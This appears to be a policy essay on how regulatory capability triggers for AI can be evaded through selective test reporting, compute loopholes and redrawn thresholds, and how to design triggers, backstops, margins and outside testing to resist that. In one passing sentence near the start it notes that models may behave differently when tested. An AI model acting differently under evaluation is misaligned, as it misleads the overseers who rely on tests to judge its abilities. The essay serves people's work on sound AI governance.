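Some of the easiest ways to avoid a trigger don't require a false statement. An evaluator can get a low score by giving a model poor instructions or too few tools, and a developer in a hurry may do this by accident. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment recommends that skilled people with enough time and resources try to get the model's best performance. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested, so a low score doesn't always mean low ability.

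A developer can also run a test several times and choose which result to publish. The best evidence of this comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there in a single month before it released Llama 4. The site let a few companies test privately and publish only the version they preferred.

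To see how much random variation in scores there was to exploit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed how much private testing matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, and puts the gain from 50 private tests at about 11 points, fading as new votes come in. Several of the study's researchers also worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The gain is probably small for most models, but a small gain can matter a great deal to a trigger because it can move a model from just below the threshold, where no duties apply, to just above it, where they all do.

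A developer trying to avoid a safeguard would report only its model's lowest score. Suppose a rule applies to models that complete at least 50 of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 55 percent. The model would score below 50 about 13 percent of the time. If the developer ran the test ten times and reported the lowest score, it would escape the rule about 76 percent of the time.

Singh and colleagues recommend banning the withdrawal of scores and limiting the number of private versions. A trigger could go further by requiring the developer to register each test in advance, report every run, and use the average or highest score. It should also require new tests after substantial further training, because otherwise a developer could test an early version and add the abilities later.

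#### Staying below a compute line

A developer can make a model more capable while keeping its training compute low. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) discusses four ways to do this: training further after the main run, building on an existing model, enlarging an existing model, and spending more compute on each answer. All four have ordinary engineering uses, so a regulator could rarely show that a developer chose one to escape the rule.

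Pistillo and Villalobos would count further training once it exceeded 15 percent of the original compute, and would count a model that learned from an existing one at up to ten times its actual total. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as 2 × 10^26 and come under the three state laws. But the multipliers come from experiments done for other purposes. Lawmakers chose to measure compute because it left little to argue about, and the multipliers would give developers something new to dispute.

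Developers could also break the rule in secret. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a developer could evade detection of large training runs with about $1.6 million of hardware at the 10^24 line that Scher and colleagues propose, $31 million at the EU's 10^25 and $3.8 billion at the states' 10^26. A government that sets a lower line therefore has to spend more on enforcement. Rahman suggests registering groups of chips by their memory as well as their speed, tracking chip sales, auditing accounts and encouraging whistleblowers.

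#### Redrawing the threshold

A company that writes its own threshold can change it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people making them. By August 2026 it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic reported that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give relevant attackers significant help, so they might have met the old one.

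thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main concern but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon. He now expects any leading laboratory to modify a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the crossing seems harmless. The change needn't be in bad faith, since a company learns more about a danger as its models approach it. The trouble is that a company with bad motives would make the same change and give much the same reasons.

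Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) at least lists its revisions, so outsiders can see that the wording changed. A law could also apply a looser threshold only to models whose training starts after the change. A company could then still correct a bad definition, but it couldn't use the correction to clear a model it had already built.

Governments exploit wording too. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, which the treaty arguably allowed. The two countries did not agree on a ban covering these missiles until 1979. LawAI uses this case to recommend fewer proxies, quick updates and a statement of purpose in the text of each rule. A stated purpose would have helped here, but only if somebody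 had the authority to enforce it.

#### Declaring early for gain

Some parties gain from a false trigger, as OpenAI would have under its AGI clause with Microsoft, so they would want high scores. Developers can raise a score without improving a model much in general. Singh and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture with 70 percent Chatbot Arena data won 49.9 percent of comparisons on a related test, against 23.5 percent for a version trained without that data. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that this was a fixed test with an AI judge and not the live site, but a contract milestone could easily depend on a fixed test. The parties would do better to use new questions that neither side has seen.

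### Four designs compared

An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty affects the choice of design. A danger will arrive at the start of one of years 1 to 5, each equally likely. The comparison counts bad years through the end of year 5, meaning years when the danger exists without the rule or the rule applies before the danger exists. A trigger starts the rule when the danger arrives, unless the tests miss the danger, in which case the rule never starts.

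If a danger is equally likely to arrive in any of five years, a rule that starts at the beginning of year 3 will sometimes be late and sometimes early. It leaves people unprotected for two years if the danger arrives in year 1 and for one year if it arrives in year 2. If the danger arrives in year 4 or 5, the rule is needless for one or two years. That makes six unprotected or needless years across the five cases, an average of 1.2. A missed trigger leaves people unprotected for three years on average, so a trigger that misses 20 percent of the time averages 0.6 unprotected years.

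| Design | Both kinds of year cost 1, 20% of triggers missed | Unprotected year costs 10, 20% missed | Unprotected year costs 10, 50% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule at once | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Date at the start of year 3 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Trigger | 0.6 | 6.0 | 15 |
| Trigger with a year-3 backstop | 0.72 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

If an unprotected year and a needless year are equally bad, the trigger alone is best, and adding the backstop makes it slightly worse because the rule sometimes starts too early. If an unprotected year is ten times as bad as a needless one, the trigger alone causes three times as much harm as an immediate rule, and is worth having only with the backstop. At a 20 percent miss rate, adding the backstop reduces total harm once an unprotected year is more than 1.25 times as bad as a needless one.

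Backstops therefore suit most safeguards but may not suit a halt to development, because an unnecessary year-long halt might do about as much harm as a year without protection.

The miss rate matters just as much. When an unprotected year counts as a loss of 10, the trigger with a year-3 backstop does better than an immediate rule only if the tests miss fewer than about 23 percent of dangers. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the immediate rule does much better. Lawmakers who distrust the tests could move the backstop to year 2, which does better than an immediate rule as long as the tests miss fewer than 40 percent of dangers. At a miss rate of 20 percent, the loss with a year-2 backstop is 1.6.

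The illustration understates the case for triggers because a later test would often find what an earlier one missed. It also assumes that the danger will arrive within five years. If there is an even chance that it won't, and an unprotected year means a loss of 10 with 20 percent missed, the expected loss is 3.5 for the immediate rule, 3.0 for the trigger and 2.4 for the trigger with a year-3 backstop. However, the illustration favors triggers by leaving out false ones, which most remedies for missed triggers make more common.

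### Improving the trigger

The baseline for the next table is the trigger with a year-3 backstop, assuming a loss of 10 for each unprotected year and a 20 percent miss rate. Each row makes one change to that baseline.

| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Move the backstop to year 2 | 1.6 |
| Impose modest duties from year 1 | 1.5 |
| Start the rule a year before the danger, and miss 5% | 1.3 |
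| Add an independent second measure, and miss 4% | 0.8 |

#### Several measures joined by "or"

If two measures each miss 20 percent of dangers for unrelated reasons, a rule triggered by either one misses only 4 percent. Training compute and test scores are a reasonable pair, because compute misses small, efficient models and tests miss models that evaluators have tested badly. A developer would have to game both to avoid the rule. But two tests run by the same team with the same weak instructions might miss the same dangers, and then the second adds almost nothing.

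The drawback is more false triggers. If three measures each go off wrongly 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, at least one of them will do so 27 percent of the time. In the illustration, the second measure is still worth adding, because even if it always started the rule a year too early, the expected cost would be about 1.2, well below 1.8.

Existing laws could make more use of alternative triggers, where meeting any one is enough. The EU comes closest, since the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, while the strictest duties in the American state laws depend on both compute and revenue. If nobody examines models below a compute threshold, a dangerous model is caught only if it also exceeds the threshold. A legislature could keep the threshold and add that an alarming test result, or an alert from independent scientists, starts the same scrutiny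 for a model of any size.

#### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds show what can happen when a trigger joins many conditions with "and". In 2017 the Bank sold bonds that paid investors high interest, on the understanding that they would lose some of their money if a serious outbreak spread among poor countries. The money would then go to those countries. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus:

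- At least twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases, and 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Laboratories had confirmed more than 20 percent of the cases.
- The number of cases in the Bank's borrowing countries was growing exponentially.

Covid-19 did not meet the last condition for a payout from the World Bank's pandemic bonds until 31 March 2020, two months after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. Nobody knew this at the time, because an outside firm needed two weeks of data to calculate the growth. A decision in early April, 122 days into the outbreak, went against a payout, and Gulf Times reported that it blocked the money for struggling health systems. On 17 April the firm announced that Covid-19 had met every condition. The World Bank allocated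 $195.84 million to 64 countries ten days later, and the money began to arrive only in mid-May, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response* (2020).

In its defence, the Bank says the poorest countries had only 4,653 reported cases, 0.62 percent of the world total, when the bonds paid out. By that measure the money came early. But the countries also needed money to prepare, and the bonds could pay only for a response. The Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly* argued against renewing the bonds, and the Bank dropped its plans for a second sale.

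The conditions were strict because investors would lose money in a false trigger and would have demanded more interest if the conditions had been looser. Donors had already paid $107.2 million in premiums. Each condition may have looked sensible alone, but together they made a delay likely. If five independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of being met on time, there is only a 59 percent chance that all five will be.

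The Bank also had a smaller fund that could pay within days if a committee approved. The fund spent $61.4 million on two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The second killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because almost no one had died of it in other countries. The committee could respond to a disaster that the bonds' payout conditions did not cover.

An AI law could easily repeat the mistake. A developer that expects a false trigger to harm it might ask for two separate tests, confirmation by a regulator, and evidence that lasts three months. Each request would sound reasonable, but the Astra episode lasted 25 days, so it would have ended before the three-month requirement could be met. A legislature could instead copy the smaller fund and let an official impose temporary safeguards while the formal conditions are still in doubt.

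#### Safety margins

A rule with a margin takes effect before a model reaches the threshold. The Carnegie primer calls this margin a "buffer". It helps because the usual tests are better at showing that a model is far from a threshold than at showing that it has reached one.

The right size for a safety margin depends on the error in the measurement. The top of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was about 4.2 times the central estimate. If the error is as wide at other horizons, a rule would have to start at a measured horizon of about 1.9 hours to be confident of catching a model with an eight-hour horizon. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, was about 2.5 times as high as its estimate for Opus 4.5. At that pace, measured horizons would grow from 1.9 to eight hours in about four months. The pace comes from two uncertain estimates, but it suggests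 that when progress is fast, a wide margin may make a rule start only a few months early.

A margin also has to reduce misses. In the illustration, starting a year early is worthwhile only if it cuts the miss rate from 20 percent to below about 14 percent. A lower threshold might not achieve that if the developer hides its results or tests weakly.

#### Graded consequences

A single threshold with a severe consequence gives a developer a strong reason to stay just below it. Several thresholds with smaller steps weaken that reason. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, but the step between them is large, because reaching Critical can halt the work.

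Duties that impose little burden can start while the evidence is unclear. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much like the one it would have had to publish if the model had crossed the threshold. It had promised to do the same for later, more capable models. Publishing the report removed most of the reason to argue about whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold.

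In the illustration, the gain from modest duties is about 0.3, assuming they cost a fifth as much as the full rule in a year when it isn't needed and prevent half the harm in a dangerous year when it isn't in force. They help most when the main trigger fails. If the tests miss half of all dangers, modest duties cut the expected cost from 3.6 to about 2.4, though an immediate rule is still better, at 2.0.

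Modest duties don't work for every danger. A partly secured data centre may only delay a skilled thief, and the theft of a model's weights can't be undone. Modest duties are most useful when they also improve the measurement, for example by requiring more frequent tests or access for outsiders.

#### Outside testing

Outside testers affect the miss rate, which matters more than any other number in the illustration. If a developer's own tests missed half of all dangers and independent testers cut that to 20 percent, the loss under the trigger with a year-3 backstop would fall from 3.6 to 1.8, and the trigger would do better than the immediate rule. This works only if the testers choose the tests and see every run. If the developer sends them only a finished score, they can check the arithmetic but not whether the developer ran the test ten times and reported one result.

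The safeguards need examining too, because a trigger can work while the protections it activates fail. Anthropic started blocking help with biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 its filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but the gap made it more inclined to think there were others it didn't know about. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports, but had not done so by August.
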